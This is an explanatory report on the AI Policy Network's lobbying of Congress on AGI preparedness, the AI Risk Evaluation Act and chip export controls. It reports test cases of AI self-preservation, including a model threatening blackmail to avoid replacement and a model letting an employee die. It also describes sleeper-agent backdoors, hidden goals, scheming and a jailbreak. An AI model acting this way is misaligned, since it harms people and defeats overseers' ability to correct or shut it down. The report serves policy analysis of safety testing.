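# The AI Policy Network's proposals to Congress on AGI preparedness and national security

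## What is the AI Policy Network, and what has it asked Congress to do?

The AI Policy Network (AIPN) is a US lobbying group that asks Congress to prepare for artificial intelligence at and beyond human level. Daniel Colson founded it and is its executive director. Mark Beall, who was the first director of AI policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, leads its dealings with lawmakers and the Trump administration. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, chief operating officer Jeffrey Starr wrote that much of the group's focus is on reducing the risk that humanity loses control of advanced AI systems. He would count it as a success if bipartisan coalitions in the House and Senate passed laws to reduce that risk.

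Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any person. At a June 2025 hearing, Beall suggested that people might compare to superintelligence as snails do to people (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He does not always distinguish between the two terms. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a speech in Washington dated 31 May, he described a race toward "artificial superintelligence or AGI itself".

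Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. At the June hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a small laboratory example. His colleagues gave the model Claude Opus 4 a role at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to expose him. Clark stressed that the set-up was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in real use. Beall pairs loss of control with weaponization risk, the risk that a person uses an AI system to cause mass harm, for example by cyberattack or with a biological weapon.

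### Two organisations, one circle of people

AIPN is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, so it may lobby without the tight limits that apply to charities. Colson also founded and heads the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a separate research organisation that polls Americans about AI, talks to the press and briefs lawmakers. AIPI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts but it may do only limited lobbying.

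AIPN and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) are legally separate, but their staff overlap heavily. Beall is also president of the institute, according to Manifund's 2026 fundraising appeal, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*. Starr runs operations at both. Daniel Eth also works across both, overseeing educational materials and researching whether automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their successors, could lead to a runaway increase in capability. Peter Wildeford, a well-known forecaster, is the institute's head of policy, but Parikh (2026) quoted him in the *Washington Times* as a representative of AIPN. An AIPI poll showing public support for AI rules and an AIPN request for those rules may therefore come from the same few people.

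Beall had previously worked in government, industry and advocacy. He co-founded Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI risk, and the Federation of American Scientists' *President of Government Affairs, AI Policy Network* credits him as co-author of a report on frontier AI risks for the State Department. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* covered his launch of a super PAC for AI safety, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. Gladstone told VentureBeat that the super PAC operated entirely separately from the company. AIPN had help with legislative strategy from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence.

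AIPN is small. Starr told donors that it needed $1.17 million for 2025. It had received $629,000 over the preceding twelve months and secured pledges of another $125,000, all from individuals, leaving a gap of about $412,000. A single donor then gave the $100,000 the appeal sought. Starr expected roughly 65% of donations to pay for core staff and about 20% for outside lobbying firms, with the rest going to legal costs, travel and a little office space. Total AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic alone spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, which is well above what AIPN needed for all of 2025.

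The institute has more money, with a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, up from spending of $1.12 million in 2025. Its recent income includes $1.635 million from two grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. This money pays for polling, research and education, and is not part of AIPN's lobbying budget.

### The lobbying filings

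AIPN began federal lobbying in 2025. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, groups that lobby Congress must report each quarter on their topics, the chambers and agencies they contacted, the names of their lobbyists and an estimate of the money involved. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025), effective 15 April, listed former congressman Chris Stewart and two of his former aides, Clay White and Liam Anderson, as lobbyists for AIPN. The firm described its issue as awareness of the good and bad that "transformative AI" could bring, especially the danger to the public from "uncontrolled superintelligence".

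AIPN spent $264,000 on in-house lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025, including $124,000 in the third quarter, according to Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying filings. Legis1 adds $85,000 for lobbying through Skyline Capitol, an outside firm, for a total of $349,000. That total probably counts some money twice, because an organisation with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in the spending it reports, and AIPN's later reports list Skyline's three lobbyists alongside the others. The $264,000 figure is therefore safer. Congress.wiki, another summary site, puts Skyline's total at $130,000 after a fourth-quarter filing, about $45,000 more than Legis1 had counted through September.

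The topics have shifted since then. In 2025 AIPN reported lobbying in eight issue areas, on subjects that included antitrust and legal liability for AI developers. By the first quarter of 2026 it reported on only four areas, which were defence, trade, the budget and science. Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter, signed on 20 April, removed homeland security from the list and named fourteen bills. Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, signed on 15 July, named eighteen, not counting the annual defence bills and several measures under the budget heading. The additions included the AI Incident Reporting Act and two more bills under trade. The team had also grown to seven lobbyists, including Anderson Ferguson, its second former congressman, and former aides to members of both parties.

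These filings list the topics AIPN lobbied on but not the positions it took. If a bill appears in one, AIPN discussed it with someone in Congress, but did not necessarily support it or every part of it. The filings don't list Beall as a lobbyist. His absence is not very surprising, because the law exempts testimony to a committee and counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying.

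### How a request becomes policy

Lobbyists call a specific action they request of lawmakers an "ask." The most visible route for an ask is a standalone bill, though most bills never leave committee. A member introduces the bill, a committee must approve it, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it.

The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces, offers a faster route. Congress passes one nearly every year, so members try to attach clauses that would be unlikely to get a vote on their own. AIPN reported lobbying on both the House and Senate versions in the second quarter of 2026. Lawmakers can also remove clauses during negotiations. They dropped provisions from the fiscal 2026 act that would have limited sales of AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms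 and upstarts*.

Congress can also fund a programme, or an agency can set one up under powers it already has. AIPN's budget entries concern funding for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) and control (keeping a system in check even when it does not). They also concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. AIPN wants Congress to fund the office and "codify" it, or write it into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close. Both 2026 reports list contacts only with the House and Senate, not with any agency.

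### The June 2025 hearing

Beall made his best-documented requests on 25 June 2025, at a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", before the House select committee that studies competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. John Moolenaar, a Republican, chaired it, and Raja Krishnamoorthi was the senior Democrat. The select committee investigates and recommends but cannot send bills to the House floor, so any legislation requested there would have to go through another committee.

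Beall testified alongside two witnesses with different concerns. Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, worried most that the United States would "tie ourselves in knots" over possible harms and move too slowly. Clark wanted tighter chip controls and more federal capacity to test AI models, through CAISI. Beall's position overlapped with Clark's on both points, so AIPN was not alone at the hearing in asking for government testing.

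Beall sorted his proposals under the headings "protect", "promote" and "prepare". "Protect" covers keeping American chips and models from adversaries. "Promote" covers spreading American AI at home and abroad, with fewer bureaucratic barriers, and here he spoke of "deregulation and acceleration". "Prepare" covers what the government should do in case AGI arrives soon, and it includes the requests most particular to AIPN.

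Representative Darin LaHood asked Beall about a moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was then debating. Beall called it a tough question. He said that thousands of state bills would slow American companies but that the public wanted guardrails, so the ideal was federal rules that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject.

### The list of requests

The table lists Beall's and AIPN's public requests beside the related items in AIPN's 2026 lobbying reports. The last two columns match only in subject.

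| Request | Where and when | Related item in the 2026 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Classified testing for loss-of-control and weaponization risk | Beall's speech, 31 May 2025; House hearing, 25 June 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
| Readiness of defence and intelligence agencies | 2025 lobbying topics, per Legis1; early warning of foreign AGI programmes in the May speech | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act; "Foreign AGI development monitoring" |
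| Tracking of exported chips | House hearing, 25 June 2025 | Chip Security Act |
| An end to the "cloud loophole", through which Chinese researchers can rent chips they may not buy | May speech | Remote Access Security Act |
| A threshold above which developers may not release a model's weights for anyone to download | May speech | None |
| Security at data centres and AI laboratories | Starr's 2025 appeal; May speech | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act |
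| Transparency rules for leading AI developers | Starr's 2025 appeal; May speech | AI Whistleblower Protection Act; AI Incident Reporting Act |
| Funding for alignment research | May speech | Budget entries on alignment and control research |
| A narrow dialogue with China on superintelligence | House hearing, 25 June 2025; a full treaty in the May speech | None |

The May speech is the fullest and boldest source, but Beall gave it in his own voice, so some of its proposals may be his more than AIPN's. The limit on open-weight release has the least support as an AIPN request because the speech is the only source for it. The proposal on the cloud loophole has more support because AIPN later reported lobbying on a bill about remote access to chips.

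Beall asked for less in front of Congress than he had a few weeks earlier. In May, he said the United States probably needed "a grand bargain with the Chinese", and that it should prepare for extraordinary measures up to nationalization if AGI development threatened the constitutional order. His written statement for the June hearing, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, said the country "may need" a treaty and did not mention nationalization. When he spoke at the hearing, he left out the treaty and asked Congress to consider a narrow dialogue if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. But he also added a request for a classified testing programme, which was not in the written statement.

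Most of AIPN's lobbying produces no such text. In one year the group held more than two dozen private events with members of Congress, typically dinners, each lasting one to three hours. Beall has also briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence. People who did not attend cannot check what AIPN asked for, how firmly it asked, or what the members answered. The quarterly reports do not provide this information either, since they name the chambers but not the offices that lobbyists visited.

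The same goes for AIPN's influence. The institute counts more than 30 members of Congress who have publicly engaged with AGI, superintelligence or loss of control without dismissing them, and it claims "substantial credit" for a sizable part of that change. It describes Beall's testimony as a turning point. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written in the week of the hearing, found a level of awareness among lawmakers that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". This supports the claim that Congress changed but does little to explain why. Some of the material that alarmed members at the hearing had come from the AI companies. Krishnamoorthi cited a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted a bunker before the release of AGI, and Representative Neal Dunn cited Anthropic's blackmail test.

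## How would the government test for loss of control and prepare for an emergency?

At the June 2025 hearing, Beall asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure two dangers in AI systems, loss of control and weaponization. He said lawmakers urgently needed data on what more powerful systems would be able to do before they could make informed choices on the public's behalf. He made the request in one sentence of his opening remarks and did not name an agency to run the programme, estimate its cost or say whether companies would have to take part.

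### What testers would do, and who would see the results

Specialists can test for weaponization fairly directly by asking a model for help with the steps of building a weapon or attacking a network, then judging how much the answers would help a real attacker. Good tests draw on secret knowledge, and the correct answers are themselves dangerous. Classifying the tests would let people with security clearances write them and compare the results with intelligence on foreign models. It would also keep the questions from developers, who might otherwise train their models to pass.

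Loss of control is harder to measure because testers have to provoke behaviour that a model may rarely show, usually by staging a scenario. Krishnamoorthi described one in which Anthropic researchers told a model named Alex that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. The model let Kyle die when given the chance. Clark confirmed this and added that Anthropic deliberately puts its models in extreme situations. Government testers could run many such scenarios and count how often a model deceives people or resists shutdown. The results would show what the model is capable of, but they would not reliably predict how often it would do the same in ordinary use.

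Some checks are also slow. Clark told the House Select Committee on the CCP about "sleeper agents", models that seem harmless until a trigger word or phrase sets off some other behaviour. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for such triggers. A programme that covered every major release would need many skilled staff.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. When Dunn asked whether he should worry about Anthropic's blackmail test, Clark said no, because AI companies publish such research openly. Outside scientists could not check classified results in the same way, and voters would have to trust the members of Congress who had seen them. AIPN also wants transparency rules for developers, which might partly compensate, but Beall did not explain how those rules would fit with the secrecy.

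The government's existing testing office, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 its agreements with companies were voluntary. Clark said they covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and some kinds of cyberattack, and that defence and intelligence staff helped with the tests. Testing therefore already drew on some secret expertise. The larger change Beall requested was to make loss of control a standard part of testing. CAISI's resources were also in doubt. Representative Jill Tokuda said at the hearing that its parent institute faced a workforce cut of up to 20% and more than $325 million in funding reductions.

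Representative Ro Khanna asked Clark whether the law should require outside verification for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early, because industry and government first had to agree on the tests. He hoped they would do so within a year. A year later, a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration showed that there was still no agreed standard for at least one important problem.

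### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Three months after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill close to what Beall had requested. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would create a programme of "standardized and classified testing" at the Department of Energy. The text does not include a reason for choosing that department, but a likely one is that it oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and so already has cleared scientists and secure computers.

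The bill would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would count as a developer, and so would a company that had only taken steps to start training one. The bill does not exempt foreign developers. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That makes the threshold hard to update. If developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing power, dangerous models could fall below it.

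Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over materials on request, which could include the system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds). Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model, so the department would need very strong security of its own.

No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. "Deploy" means giving people outside the company access, whether by selling the system or releasing it as open source. A developer that broke either rule would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

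A company that trained a model above the threshold, ignored the department's requests and sold access to the model for 30 days would owe at least $30 million. The text is unclear on whether failing to participate and deploying anyway would count as two violations, which would raise the minimum to $60 million. Fines for non-participation could also start before the sale, so 60 days of refusing to cooperate during training could add another $60 million. The daily fine has no upper limit.

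The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests. Press accounts made the bill sound stricter. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described a system of "testing and approval", and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) referred to "government clearance". But the bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests and does not define "participate". If officials decided that participating included waiting for the results, a slow test would hold up a release.

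The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would attack models as skilfully as "sophisticated malicious actors" would, and outside assessors would run their own classified evaluations where feasible. Developers would get a formal report on the risks the testers found. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options such as licensing, and then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

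The definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover both a system that undermines its own shutdown and one that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. A customer service chatbot that wrote poems might qualify. This breadth matters less than it would in an ordinary regulation, because developers are fined for failing to cooperate, not for how their models behave. It could still make the data less useful to Congress by mixing trivial faults with serious ones.

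Another weakness is that the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, pointed out. The bill would ask the secretary to recommend extra resources, but only in the plan due almost a year after enactment.

AIPN named S. 2938 in both of its 2026 lobbying reports without giving a position, and it has no known public endorsement of the bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation openly backed the bill, and MacKenzie made the case for it on the group's behalf in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, called the bill "an exciting step" despite "a handful of small issues".

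AIPN probably likes much of the bill, because it closely follows Beall's request. Both pair loss of control with weaponization and call for classified tests. One of AIPN's lobbyists, Ethan Saxon, used to be Blumenthal's deputy chief of staff, according to AIPN's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026. None of this establishes that AIPN helped write the bill or supports every clause.

The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* page still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its ideas may last longer, because a draft of a much larger bill from Senator Blackburn's office has a title on AI risk whose section headings closely match those of S. 2938.

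### Planning for an emergency

AIPN has said much less about what the government should do if a test or an accident revealed a serious danger. Legis1 summarised its 2025 lobbying as covering the "readiness" of defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies, but didn't explain what they should be ready to do. The 2026 reports mention "emergency preparedness", but AIPN repeated the same sentence under defence, trade and science, so it reads more like a stock description than a specific request. By then AIPN had also stopped listing homeland security as a lobbying area, although the Department of Homeland Security would normally have a large part in a domestic emergency.

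Some of the more specific proposals address only part of the problem. "Foreign AGI development monitoring" would give warning of a rival's progress, and the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act deals with protecting AI laboratories and data centres. Beall's proposed talks with China are also a kind of contingency plan, since he tied them to the moment when uncontrollable systems appear imminent. AIPN has not publicly said who would take charge in a crisis, what evidence would trigger a response or who could order a company to switch off a model.

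S. 2938 would go a little further by having the Energy Department use its test results to recommend "containment protocols", contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks it found. The bill does not define containment, which in AI safety usually means limiting what a system can reach, such as the internet or its own weights. The department would also draw up options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. These would all be recommendations. The bill would not give any official the power to shut down a system in an emergency, so Congress or the president would have to find that power elsewhere.

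Congress has created one planning body for advanced AI, at the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that senior defence leaders would sit on an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and study the military implications of AGI. The provision creating the committee became law on 18 December 2025 in the fiscal 2026 defence act. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the Secretary of Defense had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. It must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

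The committee's job is to develop policies for adopting AI, assess where the technology is heading, and analyse its risks and adversaries' progress. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2604, proposed a similar committee with comparable duties. According to Congress.wiki, these included a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AGI, with "ethical and policy guardrails", and a study of how close rivals were to building it. These duties overlap with AIPN's interest in military readiness, but nothing public connects the group to the clause. The defence bills in its 2026 filings are for the following year. A military committee would be an odd place to plan for a civilian emergency, such as a company losing control of a model in its own data centre.

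### AI that builds its successors

Representative Nathaniel Moran asked Beall at the hearing for a "red line" that the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall's answer applied to any country. He said people do not really build AI systems but grow them, and cannot open them up and reason about the details. In his view, the danger starts when an AGI-level system can "build itself and build its successors", and he wanted the government involved in testing at that point.

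If such a system had a hidden flaw, it might pass the flaw on to its successors, and people would have less chance to notice because they would be doing less of the work. Clark told Moran that nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design the next one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had made a similar argument to the White House that March. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that progress in automated AI research could feed on itself in a "very destabilizing" way. METR also thought it plausible that systems would acquire harmful goals, conceal them and resist attempts to remove them.

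Beall did not say how much of the work a system would have to do before it crossed the line. That makes it hard to tell when a system has crossed it, because AI systems could take over research one task at a time while people still supervise them. METR told the White House in early 2025 that systems were already improving at such tasks, and Clark expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. A government that waited until a system had clearly crossed the line could easily act too late.

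S. 2938 would deal with this slowly, because the Energy Department would have nearly a year to send Congress its first plan, which would have to cover "automated AI development capabilities". The bill's bar on deployment would apply only when a company gives outsiders access, so a company could use a powerful model internally to build the next one without triggering it. The company would still have a duty to participate, so the department's right to ask for information would be more useful here than the bar on deployment.

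### Can present methods detect the risk?

Current tests can miss a hidden danger. Anthropic's research had shown that developers can deliberately build a sleeper agent, and Clark said it was very hard to tell whether a model contained one. METR's warning about concealed goals points to a harder case, in which nobody planted the behaviour and testers do not know what would trigger it. A model that hid its goals might also behave well during tests.

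This is a serious problem for Beall's proposal because government testers would start with much the same methods, and tests that found nothing could give Congress false confidence.

Supporters can reply that the government would have better access than most outside researchers. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department ask for a model's weights and training data, which could help testers find problems that conversations with the model would not reveal. The bill also calls for blind evaluations where feasible, and its list of incidents to test for includes "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives people by hiding its abilities or aims. Testers could still miss a hidden danger. Beall asked for measurement as a first step and did not promise that it would settle the question. On the present evidence, the programme looks more useful for finding problems than for certifying that a model is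 safe.

### Would compulsory tests slow American companies?

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that the senators were acting even as the White House warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. Chemical Facility Security News objected that compulsory disclosure and fines would together make the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme", even though it would not give the Energy Department formal powers to regulate AI. The article's author was certain that active regulation would follow. The bill's requirement to recommend licensing and other permanent rules gives this objection some force.

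Witnesses at the 2025 hearing disagreed about whether safety measures would slow AI development. Representative Dusty Johnson suggested that safety and speed were in conflict, and Mahnken agreed that they could be. Clark compared safety testing to seat belts and airbags, which helped sell cars, and said Anthropic had not seen a trade-off so far. Beall argued that the United States could adopt federal safeguards and keep its lead by slowing China as well, since what mattered was America's speed relative to China's. He also thought modest rules now might prevent harsher ones later, warning that light regulation of nuclear energy had led to an accident and then to an overreaction that held the industry back for decades.

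A year later, Anthropic itself objected to a government safety demand. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) of 26 June reported that, by Anthropic's account, a federal directive had forced the company to disable two models for customers worldwide. Officials cited a "jailbreak", or way to get past safeguards, in one of the models, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides then began working on a common technical framework for judging future jailbreaks.

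Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that safety demands can be very disruptive. But the directive was a sudden order about one flaw, whereas S. 2938 would set standard tests in advance and would not require a model to pass them. Supporters could argue that an agreed test would have made the dispute less likely. The burden of S. 2938 would depend mostly on how long its tests took. If Clark's figure of a month for a single check is typical, they could cause a real delay in a fast-moving industry, though testing during training would reduce the delay.

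Supporters also think the lack of binding rules is harmful. Hawley said his bill would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter sent in July, argued that companies were building and deploying powerful systems without legally binding safety standards. It asked Congress to consider independent oversight of development and testing as well as release.

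### What federal policy already covers

CAISI's voluntary agreements covered part of what Beall requested on weaponization in 2025, but Clark did not list loss of control among their subjects. Companies could also decline to take part without a penalty comparable to the daily fines in S. 2938.

The Trump administration has since issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* called it a significant shift in the federal approach. One of the federation's new fellows plans to work on strengthening the order through independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the government's "trusted partners".

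## How would the proposals keep advanced chips and models from China?

Beall's "protect" proposals concern who can get advanced AI systems and the chips needed to build them. At the June 2025 hearing, he told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the Chinese military could "freely buy, steal, download, and weaponize" American technology, and he called this a dereliction of duty.

He put chips first because he sees the contest over AI as "fundamentally a competition for computational resources". Clark agreed. Developers train a leading model on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture. A government can count chips, license them and check where they are, but it cannot control ideas or downloaded files as easily. Mahnken said export controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the sensitive technology was well defined and few people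 had the know-how. North Korea and Iran still reached or passed the nuclear weapons threshold, and he warned that chip controls would not be enough on their own as Chinese engineers improved.

### Smuggled chips

Beall told the committee that smugglers had moved an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another advocacy group concerned with AI risk, cites 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion. Beall's figures work out to $20,000 a chip, and the fund's to roughly $36,000 to $50,000. Beall did not explain how he had valued the chips. The difference could come from the mix of chips, the smugglers' mark-up or the cost of the servers that house them.

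Both counts come from a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The fund uses that median, and Beall used a rounder, lower number. Neither figure shows how wide the range is. Later in the hearing, Beall said that "over 100,000" chips had reached China, which turned an uncertain estimate into a minimum. The scale was still unclear in December 2026, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it. McGuire (2026) discusses the questions that remained unanswered in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

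Few people now seriously dispute that some smuggling happens. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

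At the hearing, Beall called the Chip Security Act "absolutely instrumental" to preventing such diversion. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced chip that a company exports or passes on within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), leaves the choice of mechanism to Commerce. The options include inspections of the buyer's premises, company attestations and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

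In the signal method, known as a ping, a server at a known place can send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds, there and back, can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A smuggler cannot shorten the signal's travel time, so cheating would mean disconnecting the chip or getting another device to reply in its place.

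Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. A report would be due if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that nobody had diverted a chip, or if there was evidence of tampering or faked signals. These reports would give investigators leads but would not recover diverted chips. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require them if it chose to.

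Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The May 2025 version allowed 180 days, not a year, for the first mechanisms and the reporting rule. A defence bill amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August, required every exported chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The 2026 text requires only a way to verify whether a diversion has occurred, which an audit could provide. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a dishonest buyer might have time to move the evidence.

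### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them. Export rules apply when someone ships a chip abroad, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. If a customer in Shanghai rents time over the internet on a chip in a Malaysian data centre, the chip doesn't move, so the rental doesn't trigger those rules and a location check wouldn't detect it.

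Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The practice may be growing. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) described Chinese AI companies trying to rent computing capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would soon restrict it.

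The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce tools to stop Chinese firms from renting overseas data centres to reach Nvidia chips, the "cloud loophole" that Beall wanted closed. Its effect would depend on how firmly Commerce used those tools. Cloud companies would need to identify their customers, including the owners behind shell companies in third countries. If they found a forbidden customer, they could cut off access immediately, which isn't possible with smuggled chips. Clark said at the hearing that companies providing computing power around the world needed enough security to avoid "accidentally selling compute to our rivals".

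### Published weights and distillation

Chip controls have little effect on a model once its weights are on the internet. Anyone who downloads them can run the model with far less computing power than training it required, and can try to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the weights. Beall proposed a threshold for publishing weights but did not specify where it should be set. A threshold based on training compute, like the one in S. 2938, would miss small, capable models. One based on dangerous abilities would make more sense, but it would depend on the kind of government testing that Beall also requested.

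Beall worried about China downloading American technology, but American firms are now adopting Chinese open-weight models. An American threshold would not bind Chinese developers, and if China has already published a model of similar ability, withholding the American one would deny China little. The rule could also push customers towards Chinese models, which would work against Beall's aim of spreading American AI before allies have to choose "an unfriendly alternative". The case for a threshold is now strongest for American models well ahead of anything China has released. AIPN does not seem to have publicly revised its position.

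Members of Congress have also tried to limit the use of Chinese models. On the day of the hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI. Clark thought the bill sounded sensible. He said that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, posed the same risks of misuse as Anthropic's but lacked comparable safeguards. The bill would protect government data, but private companies could still use the models.

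Distillation is harder to control than downloading a model's weights because it requires only an account. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Moolenaar said DeepSeek had used distilled American models to improve its own. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, listed in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Much of the practical defence still falls to AI companies, which can look for accounts that send very large numbers of questions, though a determined copier can spread the questions over many accounts.

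### Theft from laboratories and data centres

AIPN wants better security at AI laboratories and data centres to prevent spies from copying the weights of unreleased models. A spy who did so would get the product of months of training without needing the chips that produced it. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, one of the bills in AIPN's lobbying reports, would have the National Security Agency write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states.

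The agency knows a great deal about how foreign hackers work, so its advice could be valuable. But the playbook would not fund guards, staff vetting or isolated computers, and a company racing to release a model might not follow it. It is a modest first step compared with making the security compulsory, which would require minimum standards, inspectors and probably some public money.

### The bills in December 2026

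The main chip bills depend on the annual defence bill. In July 2026, Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes prepared by the bill's leaders, would include three of them. The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). House and Senate leaders later agreed to put the three chip bills in the final version. Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

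As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. The three bills were likely to survive, but none had become law. The GAIN AI Act was dropped from the previous year's defence package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga. The committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 (Roll Call, 2026). Its release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced the MATCH Act's committee passage on 22 April.

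| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location or inventory checks on exported chips | Passed committee 42–0 in March; in the agreed defence package |
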